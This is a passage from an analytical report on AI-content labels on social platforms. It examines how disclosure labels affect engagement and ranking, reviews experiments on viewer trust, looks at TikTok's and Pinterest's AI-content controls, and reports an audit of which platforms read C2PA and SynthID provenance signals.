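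How much these losses matter depends on why viewers discount labelled work. If someone admires a photograph of a rare bird because they think the bird was really there, a label corrects a mistake, and the creator loses money that came from it. But if someone enjoys a synthetic song, then dismisses it out of prejudice once it is labelled, the label has probably hurt both the listener and the creator. The model doesn't distinguish between these cases. It measures quality before viewers learn an item's origin and doesn't count their satisfaction, so it can't show whether they are better off.

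The claim about creators' total profit is also weaker for a feed than for the platform in the model. In the model, human creators earn the same with or without the rule. In a feed, posts compete for limited space, so when a labelled post loses viewers, another post may gain them. Part of what creators who use AI lose would then go to other creators. The model also assumes that each creator makes one item, which leaves out operators who use AI to publish thousands, and that income comes from the platform. Many AI influencers earn money by promoting products, and their sponsors may care even more than viewers about whether a person is real.

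In the model, once AI work is good enough, a more accurate detector lowers the profit of a platform that requires disclosure, because it exposes popular items. Such a platform may therefore not improve detection voluntarily. Meta invests heavily in AI and has built its own generator into Instagram, so it may have mixed feelings about finding every undisclosed AI post. But its stated reason for the limits is that users want to know what is real, and a loss of trust across the whole service could cost more than the model allows for.

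### Wrong flags and free appeals

Wu and colleagues assume that the software is equally accurate on AI-made and human-made items, so at 60% accuracy it wrongly flags 40% of human work. They then assume that every affected creator wins an appeal at no cost, so these errors don't affect human creators' income. These assumptions simplify the mathematics but are not true of Instagram.

The earlier calculations still hold if the false positive rate is much lower, because only the share of AI items that the platform catches affects the choice between disclosure and concealment. But a cautious detector that flags very few human photographs will usually miss more synthetic ones, which makes concealment more attractive.

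Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, quotes Instagram's admission that its systems "may not always get this right" and warns that wider enforcement could produce more false positives. Meta made similar errors in 2024 with its "Made with AI" label. Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, a case study that Meta submitted, describes how flags on lightly edited items surprised many creators. Under the December rule, a photographer whose work is wrongly flagged can lose recommendations as well as get an embarrassing label. Meta exempts minor edits, but its systems have to identify them correctly.

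A photographer whose real picture is wrongly flagged as AI-made may do better to declare, falsely, that AI made it than to wait for a review. Suppose an AI label would halve the picture's value. She is then better off making the false declaration if the picture would lose more than half of its audience during the review. This is most likely with news photographs, which lose their audience quickly. If many photographers did this, viewers would see AI labels on real photographs, and the labels would become less useful. Meta might also take the false declarations as confirmation that its detector was right.

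Meta could reduce this risk by keeping a post eligible while it reviews a first appeal, at least for accounts with no earlier violations. Some deceptive accounts would abuse the delay, but only once each if a rejected appeal counted against them. Accepting evidence that photographers already have, such as original files, would also help. Lacsina reports in *Posting AI images on Facebook or Instagram?* that Instagram has introduced a "Captured with a camera" label for pictures it can verify, including cropped or brightened ones. Photographers whose cameras cannot supply that proof would still depend on the review.

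## Experiments on what AI labels do to viewers

Whether creators gain by hiding their use of AI depends on how viewers react to a label. Ranking also depends on those reactions, even where a platform says the label has no effect. Instagram said that its optional AI label would not affect reach, and YouTube reportedly does not penalise labelled videos. Both companies may well have kept the label out of their ranking rules, but a recommender that predicts engagement will still learn to show labelled posts less if viewers skip them.

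### From a label to a lower rank

For *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk and Karahalios (2026) interviewed creators, including one who makes finance posts for Instagram. This creator had not disclosed small AI edits for fear that viewers would see the label, assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past. If they did, the platform would record fewer likes and shares, and the ranking model would predict fewer from the next viewer. The post's score would then fall, and fewer people would see it.

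This can happen even if the label is not an input to the model. The model can learn the change from the post's own early results, or from features that often accompany labels, such as a particular account, sound or visual style. In the second case, an unlabelled post that resembles labelled ones could also lose reach, even if a person made it.

The loss can lower a post's rank as much as a deliberate demotion. In the first section's worked example, item A scored 0.30 and item B 0.28. If a label cut A's likes by 7.5% and its shares by 7%, roughly the drop that researchers measured on TikTok, A's score would fall to about 0.27, behind B. A 7% cut in shares could also stop the spread of a post on the edge of wide circulation.

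A platform that also demoted labelled posts would therefore penalise them twice. It could instead estimate how much the label reduces engagement and raise the post's score to compensate, but the label would then still be a ranking signal. This correction is most justified when viewers misread the label, for example by assuming that AI generated all of a photograph that it only lightly retouched.

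### Engagement on TikTok and in experiments

TikTok has labelled more than a billion videos as AI-generated, according to *TikTok AI disclosure policy* (Rodrigue, 2026), so even a small effect per video matters. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024; fuller version 2026) compared how audiences responded to TikTok posts before and after the platform made disclosure mandatory. The data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to Science Says' newsletter summary, *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*. Posts with a disclosure received 7 to 8% fewer likes and about 7% less combined engagement.

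These reactions come from a real feed, but creators often decide which posts to label, and the posts they label may differ from the rest. The number of likes also depends on how many people TikTok showed the post to, so some of the drop could come from the recommender and not from viewers' dislike of labels. Disclosure also reduced engagement in the eight preregistered experiments that Carney and colleagues report, where no recommender decided which posts participants saw.

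Carney and colleagues tested several explanations for the drop. Participants felt less of a one-sided bond with the creator, partly because they assumed that the creator had made less effort. According to Science Says, they rated creators' effort 15.6% lower and felt 14.5% less connected to them. Neither concerns about quality nor a general aversion to AI accounted for the drop. Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* reports that the difference in connection disappeared when the disclosure mentioned Photoshop's neural filters, which sound harder to use. A recommender trained on these reactions would therefore rank a post lower partly because of viewers' guesses about effort, which can be wrong.

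A 7% loss leaves a post with about 93% of its value. In Wu and colleagues' model of disclosure, creators do better by disclosing if a post keeps at least 77% of its value, even with weak detection and no penalty, so the average TikTok creator would have little reason to hide AI use. But the average leaves out posts that nobody labelled, and their creators may have had the most to lose from a label.

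In a 2026 study by Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer, described by Copenhagen Business School, an AI label reduced engagement far more on emotional posts, such as a travel influencer's sunset, than on posts that explain a product or give practical information. Sherlock Communications adds that engagement was lowest for posts described as fully AI-generated, while "AI-enhanced" posts fell between those and human-made ones. A single platform-wide estimate of how much a label reduces engagement would therefore be too low for emotional posts and too high for informational ones.

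Advertisers may lose more from AI labels. MediaPost's *IAB* (2026) reports an estimate by the IAB, an advertising trade body, that labelling cuts clickthroughs by a third. The IAB accepts that loss where AI could mislead consumers but objects to it elsewhere. Its members have a commercial interest in narrower labelling rules, and clicking on an advertisement is quite different from liking a friend's video.

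Other experiments found that labels had little effect on engagement. Sherlock Communications describes a 911-person experiment, presented at the CHI 2025 conference, in which labels helped participants recognise AI content but did not significantly change how likely they were to like, comment or share. LeeYouk and Karahalios report a similar result from Wittenberg and colleagues, whose labels describing only AI origin had little effect on participants' stated intention to engage. A label that tells viewers how a video was made has arguably done its job even if it doesn't change whether they like it, though Tubefilter's *TikTok's AI labels might not be effective* (2026) treats findings like these as a disappointment for TikTok.

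Sample size may explain most of the conflict with the TikTok data. If 10% of viewers normally like a post, a 7.5% drop would leave 9.25%, and a study that counted likes would need about 24,000 viewers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ratings on a scale need fewer people, but an experiment with 911 participants could still easily miss an effect of this size. Stated intentions are also a different measure from behavior, because survey participants consider each post at a researcher's request, whereas people scrolling a feed may decide within a second. For ranking, the TikTok figures deserve more weight, since recommenders train on what people do.

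### Signed photographs in the news

Labels that show where a real photograph came from might have the opposite effect. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues tested this on 6,114 adults in the US, the UK and Norway in late 2024 (*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*, 2026). Each participant saw previews of six articles from their own country, three from a highly trusted outlet, such as BBC News, and three from a less trusted one, such as *The Sun*. Each photograph had either nothing below it, a Content Credentials logo, the source details (photographer, date and place), or a full record that also covered verification and edits. The table gives the average increase over no label on seven-point scales.

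| Label | Trust in the outlet | Credibility of its images | Transparency of its images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo only | +0.13 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Source details | +0.29 | +0.54 | +1.51 |
| Full record | +0.50 | +0.77 | +2.01 |

The transparency gains are unsurprising, since participants were asked whether it was clear who had made the image and when, and the longer labels gave that information. The increase in trust is more informative. The full record raised trust by 0.50 points, about half the gap between the more and less trusted outlets, and the gains were slightly larger for the less trusted ones. But the label explained only about 2% of the variation in each person's trust ratings, and the logo alone, which is about all a feed has room for, made no difference in the US.

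Trattner and colleagues used only real photographs, mostly with articles about finance and economics. They generated any details of a photograph's origin that were not public, and used the same placeholder text for edits. Participants were therefore responding to the appearance of a detailed record, so an untrustworthy outlet could presumably also gain trust by displaying one.

Labels can increase trust without increasing engagement. *Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System* (Forstner, Lysova et al., 2025) tested provenance labels on 202 people in the UK and US using a working recommender. In each of three rounds, participants picked one of four recommended articles. One group saw no labels. For the others, two of the four articles carried either a C2PA label or a new "Image Trust Score" modelled on the letter grades on food packaging. All the labels made people trust the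 articles they picked more, but did not significantly affect which ones they picked.

If that holds in real feeds, a recommender trained on clicks would learn nothing from provenance labels, and signed items would reach more people only if the platform deliberately ranked them higher. But the experiment was too small to settle this. Each group made about 150 choices, so the researchers would probably have missed a shift towards labelled articles of less than about 11 percentage points. The labels described only the picture, but 44% of participants thought they showed how trustworthy the article was, and no more than 6% in any group clicked for an explanation.

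In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Feng, Ritchie and colleagues showed 595 people in the US and UK a mock Twitter feed, then the same feed with provenance information added. Participants became more doubtful of deceptive pictures, especially ones assembled from several sources. But when the provenance record was incomplete or invalid, some also came to disbelieve honest media.

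Trattner and colleagues gave participants genuine photographs with complete records, while Feng and colleagues included deceptive media and faulty records. A real feed is closer to the second experiment. If viewers engage less with pictures they distrust, honest photographs with damaged records could lose reach, and photographers might do better to remove a broken record than to post it.

### Labels on text

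Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, used a sample that represents the British population better than the volunteer panels common in this field. In mid-2024 they showed 3,861 people an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC news page. For half of them, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. The label reduced the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale, about 4% of the scale's range. It also reduced interest in learning more about the policy by 0.096 on a four-point scale, but did not change support for the policy or general concern about misinformation.

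The drop in interest is the result most relevant to ranking, but participants saw the label after reading the article, whereas people scrolling through a feed usually see it before deciding whether to stop. The label reduced perceived accuracy less among participants who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. Based on Wang and colleagues' figures, the penalty was about 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. They suggest that the explanation made AI writing seem more normal. If so, the penalty may already be smaller than it was in 2024, when 53% of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI or weren't sure.

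Viewers also have to notice the label. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German experiment in which labelling a short text on nutrition had no meaningful effect on its ratings. Only about 42% of those who read the labelled version reported that the text mentioned a source. A platform could therefore influence reach through the size and position of its label without changing its ranking code.

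### Describing the method or warning of harm

Platforms can use labels that describe how an item was made, such as "AI-generated", or labels that warn viewers, such as "misleading". Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, compared the two in April 2025 with 877 German Instagram users. Each person judged whether the events in twelve Instagram-style posts had happened. Six posts showed genuine news photographs and six showed AI-generated or AI-altered images. One group saw no labels, and each of the other two saw one of the labels on three randomly chosen AI images. "AI-generated" cut belief by 0.27 standard deviations and "Misleading" by 0.28, each about 9 points on a 100-point scale.

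The near-identical results cannot isolate the effect of a warning, because the text below the "Misleading" label also said that the post contained AI-generated media. A fair test would need a warning that left out the image's origin. Pawelczyk and colleagues compare their results with an earlier American experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, in which "AI-generated" reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "Manipulated" by 0.27. That experiment showed only manipulated content and took place in December 2023, so the country, the year and the mix of posts could each explain why the German effect was larger.

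Wording seems to matter more for sharing. LeeYouk and Karahalios conclude from Wittenberg and colleagues' work that warnings of harm, alone or combined with a note about AI, are better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation. Such warnings would also be better at reducing its reach through the recommender. But a platform can only fairly attach a warning once it knows that an item misleads, and it could then demote the item directly. Labels that state only the origin cover far more posts, but they also lower belief in accurate material, since Wang and colleagues' label reduced an article's perceived accuracy even though the text was the same.

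### Effects on unlabelled items

When some posts carry an AI label, viewers may assume that the others are real. Pawelczyk and colleagues call this the implied authenticity effect. People who saw labels rated unlabelled images as more authentic by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, roughly a fifth the size of the direct effect.

Much of this increase may have been a benefit, because most of the unlabelled images were real. The increase was 2.4 points for genuine photographs and 1.1 points for unlabelled AI images, and the second figure was not statistically significant. If we take both figures at face value, labelling reduces average belief in AI images as long as the platform labels more than about 11% of them. LeeYouk and Karahalios cite an audit in which platforms had labelled 33% of the deepfakes sampled. The 11% calculation assumes that people see labelled and unlabelled fakes equally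 often. If labelled fakes lose engagement and unlabelled ones replace them in the feed, people will see more of the fakes they are inclined to believe.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, separated the origin of the image from the truth of the claim. Participants judged 24 simulated posts, six for each combination of a true or false claim with a human-made or AI-generated image. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels, and one saw some incorrect labels. According to LeeYouk and Karahalios, labels reduced belief in false claims with AI images, but also made participants more receptive to false claims with human-made images and more sceptical of true claims with labelled images. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* (2026) similarly reports that labels lowered trust in true posts about science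 and raised it in false ones.

These results support the earlier examples. Because viewers treat a label about origin as a judgment about truth, the real flood footage with a false caption gains credibility and the accurate synthetic diagram of a heart loses it. The effect may be weaker outside the laboratory. Höltervennhoff and colleagues told the two labelled groups that the platform had a system for labelling images that might be AI-generated, and asked everyone to look for false claims. People scrolling for amusement may not draw any conclusion from a missing label.

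Positive labels might help. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite an experiment by Pennycook and colleagues in which adding "Verified" labels to some true news headlines removed the extra belief in unmarked ones. A "Captured with a camera" label could have a similar effect for photographs, though authentic ones from older cameras would then look doubtful.

### What a ranking experiment would have to measure

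In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers chose the posts, so a label could change what participants thought but not what they saw next. A ranking experiment would have to count how often the feed shows labelled AI items, undisclosed AI items and human-made items. It would also have to record what replaces the items that lose reach, because viewers gain little if a demoted AI video is replaced by an equally dull human-made one.

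The experiment would also have to separate the labels' effect on viewers from the effect of the recommender learning from those viewers. A platform could randomly divide users into three groups. The first would see no labels. The second would see labels, but the ranking model would not learn from its behaviour. The third would see labels, and the model would learn from its behaviour. The difference between the first two groups would show how viewers react, and the difference between the last two would show how much the recommender's learning adds. Each group would need its own copy of the model. With a shared one, posts that the third group skipped because of their labels would also lose reach in the first. A fourth group could see labels and have labelled posts deliberately demoted, which would show whether demotion achieves anything that labels alone do not.

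Engagement can't be the only measure of success, because the recommender already optimises for it. The platform could also ask a random sample of users whether they felt misled and whether their time was well spent, test what they believe about events in their feed, and check whether they still use the service months later.

Creators' responses are harder to measure. If only 1% of viewers are in the demotion group, a creator will barely notice the lost reach and has little reason to change. To find out whether demotion makes creators disclose AI use, give up AI or evade detection, the platform would have to apply it to everything that randomly chosen creators post, or to whole countries, and track the affected creators' uploads, disclosures and income. It would also have to track wrongly flagged creators separately. If a rule halved the reach of 1% of human creators by mistake, the total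 reach of human-made work would fall by only 0.5%, and the rule could look harmless.

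## User controls over AI content on TikTok and Pinterest

A platform that demotes AI-generated items for everyone applies one weight to viewers who disagree about AI. In late 2025, Pinterest and TikTok each announced a setting that lets users adjust that weight in their own feeds. In the first section's worked example, item A scored 0.30 and item B scored 0.28. Suppose A is AI-generated and one viewer has asked for less AI. If the platform multiplies the scores of AI items by 0.8 for that viewer, A falls to 0.24 and ranks below B in that viewer's feed only. A multiplier of 1.2 for a viewer who has asked for more AI would raise A to 0.36. Neither company has published its formula, so the real adjustment may work differently.

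### TikTok's slider

In June 2025 TikTok launched Manage Topics, a set of sliders for more than ten subjects such as travel and sport (TikTok, 2025). According to Social Media Today, users find it under Settings, then Content Preferences. That November, TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) announced a test of another slider there, for AI-generated content in the For You feed. TechSpot reports that each slider has five positions: a default, two for seeing less and two for seeing more. In a March 2026 announcement for sub-Saharan Africa, TikTok still described the AI slider as a test (TikTok, 2026).

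The lowest setting on TikTok's AI content slider reduces AI videos without removing them all. TikTok says the slider should help people tailor their feeds "rather than removing or replacing content in feeds entirely". The company has not explained whether the slider lowers the scores of AI videos or limits how many appear. If it halved their scores, an AI video that started at 0.70 would drop to 0.35 and still rank above a human-made one at 0.28. A limit of one AI video in ten would hold back even very popular AI videos.

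AI also fits poorly in a list of topics, because content on any of the other topics can be AI-generated. TikTok gives the example of someone who loves AI-generated history videos and wants more of them. With a single slider, that person can't ask for those without also asking for AI-generated videos about pets and news.

TikTok uses creators' labels, its own detection models and Content Credentials to decide which videos the slider affects. Together, these had helped it label more than 1.3 billion videos by November 2025. TikTok requires creators to label AI content only if it is realistic. The slider therefore misses an AI-generated cartoon soap opera about fruit unless the creator labels it voluntarily or another signal identifies it, though many people who turn the slider down probably want to avoid that kind of video.

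Labels can also disappear when someone edits a video elsewhere and uploads it again. TikTok therefore began adding an invisible watermark that only it can read to videos made with its own AI tools and to uploads with Content Credentials. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls* that TikTok has since opened a public checker that looks for this watermark and tells people whether an image or video came from TikTok's AI tools. The checker is little help to someone wondering why the slider did not filter out a clip from another company's generator.

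### Pinterest's switches

People use Pinterest to collect images, called Pins, for projects such as decorating a room. An AI-generated living room may show furniture that nobody sells, so the image's origin matters in practice even if the picture is attractive. Pinterest's *Introducing Gen AI Labels* (April 2025) announced labels for image Pins that the company detects "may have been generated or modified" with AI, and an option to see fewer such Pins.

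In October Pinterest added a setting called "GenAI interests", which consists of switches for seeing less AI content in particular categories. This is cruder than the company's promise, repeated in ChannelX's *Pinterest give users more control over GenAI content* (2025), that users could decide "exactly how much" AI content they see. The first categories included beauty, art, fashion and home decor, and The Durango Herald lists later additions such as architecture, health, entertainment, and food and drink. Users can therefore reduce AI home decor and keep AI art, which TikTok's slider does not allow.

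Pinterest's switches are under "refine your recommendations" in the settings. EMARKETER's *Pinterest ups genAI controls to address user, advertiser concerns* reports that users can also reach them from the three-dot menu on a Pin, where someone annoyed by a picture is more likely to look. According to PPC Land, users can change their choices at any time.

The setting works only when Pinterest recognises an image as AI-made. IPTC, the news industry body that maintains a widely used photo metadata standard, reports that Pinterest reads the AI markers in that metadata. A screenshot of the image normally lacks these markers. Pinterest presumably uses image classifiers too, because 404 Media describes artists whose hand-drawn work was labelled "AI modified", and a scan of a drawing would not usually contain such a marker.

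On 25 November 2026, Pinterest also began letting parents limit AI content in a teenager's recommendations, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *Pinterest Gives Parents a Say in How Much AI Content Teens See*.

### Whether the controls work

Neither company has published how many people use its control or how much less AI content those people see, and there appears to be no controlled test of either one. The closest is an informal trial by a writer for The Verge. According to AI Directory's summary of the article, the writer had trouble finding the settings on Pinterest and the art site DeviantArt, and still saw many posts that looked AI-made after using them. The writer may have misjudged some of those posts, and had no second account for comparison.

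In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on two other ways of steering TikTok's feed: skipping videos and marking them "Not Interested". They used automated accounts on simulated phones. Each account first showed an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting by searching for the topic and watching 25 of the results. It then scrolled through 200 videos in the For You feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest.

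The researchers copied each account's feed history onto new accounts to test different responses from the same starting point. For the next 200 videos, some copies skipped everything, while others watched videos on the topic and then marked them "Not Interested". For a final 200 videos, half of the copies went back to just watching videos on the topic. The researchers repeated this procedure five times for each topic.

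Both responses reduced the unwanted topic, and "Not Interested" usually reduced it more. But TikTok hides that button in the share menu or behind a long press. Many accounts that stopped objecting and started watching the topic again soon had feeds full of it. This happened more often with cooking and fitness than with betting.

TikTok's AI slider should be less tiring to use than objecting to every video, because it is a single setting. But watching behaviour may still outweigh it. Engadget's *TikTok is making it easier to control what is (and isn't) in* quotes TikTok's statement that the topic sliders "can influence how often" a topic appears, which does not guarantee that a slider will override what someone watches. This conflict matters more for AI than for cooking, because people recognise a recipe but may mistake a synthetic clip for a real one. Someone who has asked for less AI may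 therefore watch such a clip to the end, and the recommender may treat that as a reason to show more AI content.

Researchers could test the slider well with copied accounts. They could set one copy to the lowest level, leave the other at the default, have both skip every video, and ask independent reviewers to count the AI videos. The reviewers could not use TikTok's own labels, because the slider relies on them. If 59% of the default feed were AI-generated, one pair of accounts scrolling through 200 videos each would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 45%. Videos in a feed resemble one another, so the test would need several pairs. A third copy could use the lowest setting but watch AI videos in full, to show whether TikTok gives more weight to the setting or the behaviour.

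### The case for letting viewers decide

A rule like Snapchat's, which withholds wholly AI-generated videos from everyone's recommendations, hurts both the people who make AI videos and the people who enjoy them. Nova News quotes Bob Doyle, a YouTuber who covers AI media, describing the attack on slop as "the criticism of some individual's creative expression". With a user control, creators lose reach only among people who have asked to see less AI content, and the platform does not have to judge whether AI videos are worthwhile.

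The same design limits the harm from false positives. Suppose 5% of users choose to see less AI content, and the setting removes 80% of flagged items from their feeds. An illustrator whose drawings are wrongly flagged would lose about 4% of her reach, while a platform-wide exclusion would remove her drawings from all recommendations. But people who care about drawing may be the most likely to choose this setting. If 40% of her potential audience had done so, she would lose 32% of her reach, and the viewers she lost would be the ones who most wanted handmade work.

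Creators also have less reason to hide their use of AI when few viewers filter it out. If the setting removes 80% of labelled items and 5% of viewers use it, an honest label reduces a post's reach by 4%, apart from any dislike among the people who still see it. In Wu and colleagues' model, with 60% detection accuracy and no penalty, creators prefer to conceal their use of AI once a label reduces a post's value by more than about 23%. The filter would reach that threshold when about 29% of the audience uses it. A popular filter would therefore need better detection or a penalty for missing labels, as a platform-wide rule does.

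### Errors in the signal

A user control can act only on the AI items that the platform recognises. Suppose a feed of 1,000 videos includes 300 AI ones, and the platform recognises a third of them, about the share of deepfakes that platforms had labelled in the audit that LeeYouk and Karahalios cite. If the lowest setting removes 80% of the recognised videos, 80 disappear and 220 AI videos remain. If the platform fills the 80 places with unflagged videos that have the same mix of AI and non-AI content as those already in the feed, about 18 of the replacements will also be AI-generated. The user would then see 238 AI videos, only about 21% fewer than before.

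At the default setting, two-thirds of the AI videos have no label. After a user asks for less AI, more than 90% of those that remain have none, because the setting mostly removes labelled videos. The user may also be more inclined to believe the remaining AI videos, as people in Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiment were with unlabelled images. Platforms could reduce this risk by stating next to the control that it misses many AI items.

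People who want better results can train the feed by hand, though Egbon (2026) notes in *You can block AI slop and spam on these social media platforms* that this takes "dedicated effort" on some sites. The artist Eva Toorenent told 404 Media that she removed most AI images from her Pinterest feed by rejecting them one by one, which took a lot of time. Because this method uses her judgment instead of Pinterest's detector, it can catch images without metadata, but only if she recognises them as AI-generated.

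### People who keep the default

Kaplan and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people rarely adopt controls for limiting unwanted content, because the controls are hard to use or do not work well. If 5% of TikTok's users turned the slider down and each saw 21% less AI content, total viewing of AI content would fall by about 1%. Making that setting the default for everyone would reduce it by 21%.

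TikTok's default feed can contain a lot of AI content. Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing tools, classed 59% of 10,742 videos shown to new TikTok accounts as AI slop, three times the rate on YouTube Shorts (Constantin, 2026, *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*). Established users may see much less, since TikTok can use their viewing history to choose videos. But new users are also the least likely to know that TikTok has a slider for AI content.

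A low rate of use would not show that people like the default, since some may not have found the setting and others may have tried it and noticed no difference. Platforms could learn more by asking people directly. TikTok already invites people to pick topics of interest when they open an account, and it could also ask then how much AI content they want, with no answer selected in advance. Many would skip the question, as Kaplan and colleagues' automated accounts skipped the one about topics, but everyone would know they had a choice.

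Parental settings face the same difficulty. Priyadarshini (2026), in *TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, and YouTube are failing kids with broken safety features*, describes research on 86 child-safety features, more than half of which were broken, buried or missing. The researchers did not test Pinterest, but a parent has to find and turn on its AI control before it has any effect.

### Taste and deception

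User choice makes sense when people disagree about what they enjoy. It does little for someone who believes that an AI-generated doctor is real, because that person doesn't know there is AI content to turn down. The harm can also spread to others. If a viewer leaves the slider at its default, believes a fake report about a polling station and passes it on to neighbours, the neighbours' own settings can't protect them.

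Southern (2026), in *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics*, reports that in July 2026 TikTok announced a test of software to detect accounts that post AI-generated spam about politics, finance and medicine, where mistaken beliefs can be harmful. The measure applies regardless of viewers' slider settings. Like the slider, it depends on accurate detection, and Hindi (2026) quotes Daniel Romero, a University of Michigan researcher, who considers distinguishing AI-generated content from ordinary spam one of the biggest challenges.

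A platform can combine a general rule with individual choice, as Meta has done with other material. According to the Shorenstein Center's *Reduce low-quality information in your social media feed*, Meta lowered the ranking of clickbait, spam and posts that fact-checkers had rated false, and let users lower it further. For AI content, a platform could exclude undisclosed realistic material from everyone's recommendations, as Meta now does, and let each viewer decide how much disclosed material to see. That would make the slider's purpose clearer, though creators who disclosed would still lose the viewers who had opted out.

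Some smaller services give users more control over AI content than TikTok or Pinterest does. Coda Music, a streaming service with about 2,500 users, lets them block AI music from suggested playlists entirely, according to Nova News. It relies on users to report AI artists, which would be much harder to manage with Deezer's 90,000 AI tracks a day. EU law gives people the choice of a feed that does not use profiling, but that feed can still be full of AI content. Indicator reports that users of the social network Bluesky can filter out AI content by subscribing to a third-party labelling service. If one labeller keeps flagging hand-drawn art, they can switch to another, whereas Pinterest users have to accept Pinterest's judgment or turn the filter off.

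## An audit of whether platforms read provenance signals

Measures like TikTok's slider depend on how much AI content the platforms recognise. In August and September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues tested this on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube for *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026). They uploaded fresh files from ten AI tools and noted which files received an AI label. They also collected 10,722 public posts and examined 500 of them by hand.

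Outsiders can see a label but not a ranking score, so labels are the best available evidence of what a platform recognises. But platforms may recognise more than they label. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, that many platforms read C2PA records but sometimes use them only internally. A platform could therefore demote a post because of its origin without labelling it.

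### Seventeen files on four platforms

For the upload test, Rijsbosch and colleagues asked each generator for a hyperrealistic image and a hyperrealistic video of a person walking down the street. Some could make only one of the two, which left 17 files. Free checking tools found machine-readable signs of AI in 15 of them. The other two, from Luma, had only a visible watermark.

On 21 September the researchers posted the files from an empty account with standard settings and checked for labels 24 hours later. YouTube accepted only the eight videos, so there were 59 uploads. The platforms labelled 36 of them, or 61%. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8.

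| Tool and files | Machine-readable signal | Instagram | TikTok | X | YouTube (video only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, image and video | C2PA, SynthID | Both | Both | Both | Yes |
| Grok, image and video | C2PA | Both | Both | Both | No |
| CapCut, image and video | C2PA | Both | Both | Neither | Yes |
| OpenAI, image and video | C2PA, plus SynthID on the image | Both | Neither | Both | No |
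| Adobe, image and video | C2PA | Both | Video | Neither | Yes |
| Kling AI, image and video | Other metadata | Neither | Video | Neither | No |
| Luma, image and video | None | Image | Neither | Neither | Yes |
| HappyHorse, video | Other metadata | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Runway, image | C2PA, SynthID | Yes | No | Yes | |
| Meta AI, image | Photo metadata | Yes | Yes | No | |

Missing signals can explain only five of the 23 unlabelled uploads, all from Luma. The other 18 files carried a sign of AI that anyone could have read with a free tool.

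Each platform labelled everything from its own company's generator (Meta AI on Instagram, CapCut on TikTok, Grok on X and Gemini on YouTube). Gemini was the only tool whose files all four platforms labelled.

The type of signal doesn't explain the remaining differences. The videos from OpenAI, Grok, CapCut and Adobe all carried a verifiable C2PA record and no SynthID watermark, yet X labelled only the OpenAI and Grok videos. TikTok labelled Adobe's video but not its image. YouTube didn't label the OpenAI and Grok videos but did label Luma's, which had no machine-readable signal, so it probably used its own detector for that one.

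In March 2026, IPTC traced similar mismatches to differences in where AI generators wrote their markers and where platforms looked for them. Meta AI wrote its marker into ordinary photo metadata, while OpenAI and Google wrote theirs into C2PA records, using different versions of the standard. Instagram seemed to read only the photo metadata, and LinkedIn only the C2PA records. Pinterest read both but could not interpret Google's more complex records. IPTC recommends that every generator write the marker in both places.

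Alexios Mantzarlis of Indicator found those mismatches by posting more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what he posted there, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105. In Indicator's first test, in October 2025, five platforms labelled 169 of 516 posts, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own generators.

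Instagram's labelling rate rose from 14% in March to 82% in September. The two tests used different mixes of tools, but in September Instagram labelled all five files from the three companies that Mantzarlis had tested, so it had probably started reading C2PA records in between. YouTube may have stopped reading OpenAI's records, since it labelled everything from OpenAI in March but missed the one OpenAI video in September. However, the researchers made that video through OpenAI's developer site, so it may have been unusual, and a single file isn't enough to tell.

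The same caution applies to every cell in the table, since Rijsbosch and colleagues tested one file per tool and format, from one account, on one day. Mantzarlis found that even the upload device could change the result. The overall pattern is better supported than any single cell, because platforms missed files with readable signals in three tests over a year.

### Signals lost on upload

Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded their own posts, where the platforms allowed it, to see which of the original signals remained in the files. Most were gone, and the only ones left were those that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools can detect, such as Google's SynthID watermark.

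The AI Incident Database reproduces a *Washington Post* report on an earlier test that found the same loss. Reporters posted an AI-generated video on eight platforms. All eight stripped its provenance marker, and only YouTube told viewers that AI had made the video. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms should preserve these records. TikTok already does something close to this by consistently writing a new signal into the posts it labels. Only some downloads from YouTube contained C2PA signals.

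When platforms strip provenance records, ranking on those records can favour the person who copies an item over the person who made it. Suppose someone makes a realistic storm video with Adobe's generator and posts it on Instagram and YouTube. Both platforms labelled Adobe's video in the test, so both could apply a ranking rule to it. If a stranger downloads the Instagram version and uploads it to YouTube, the copy arrives without its record. Unless YouTube's detector identifies the copy as AI-generated from its images, a rule against undisclosed AI video would catch the maker's upload but miss the stranger's.

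### Labels on posts already in circulation

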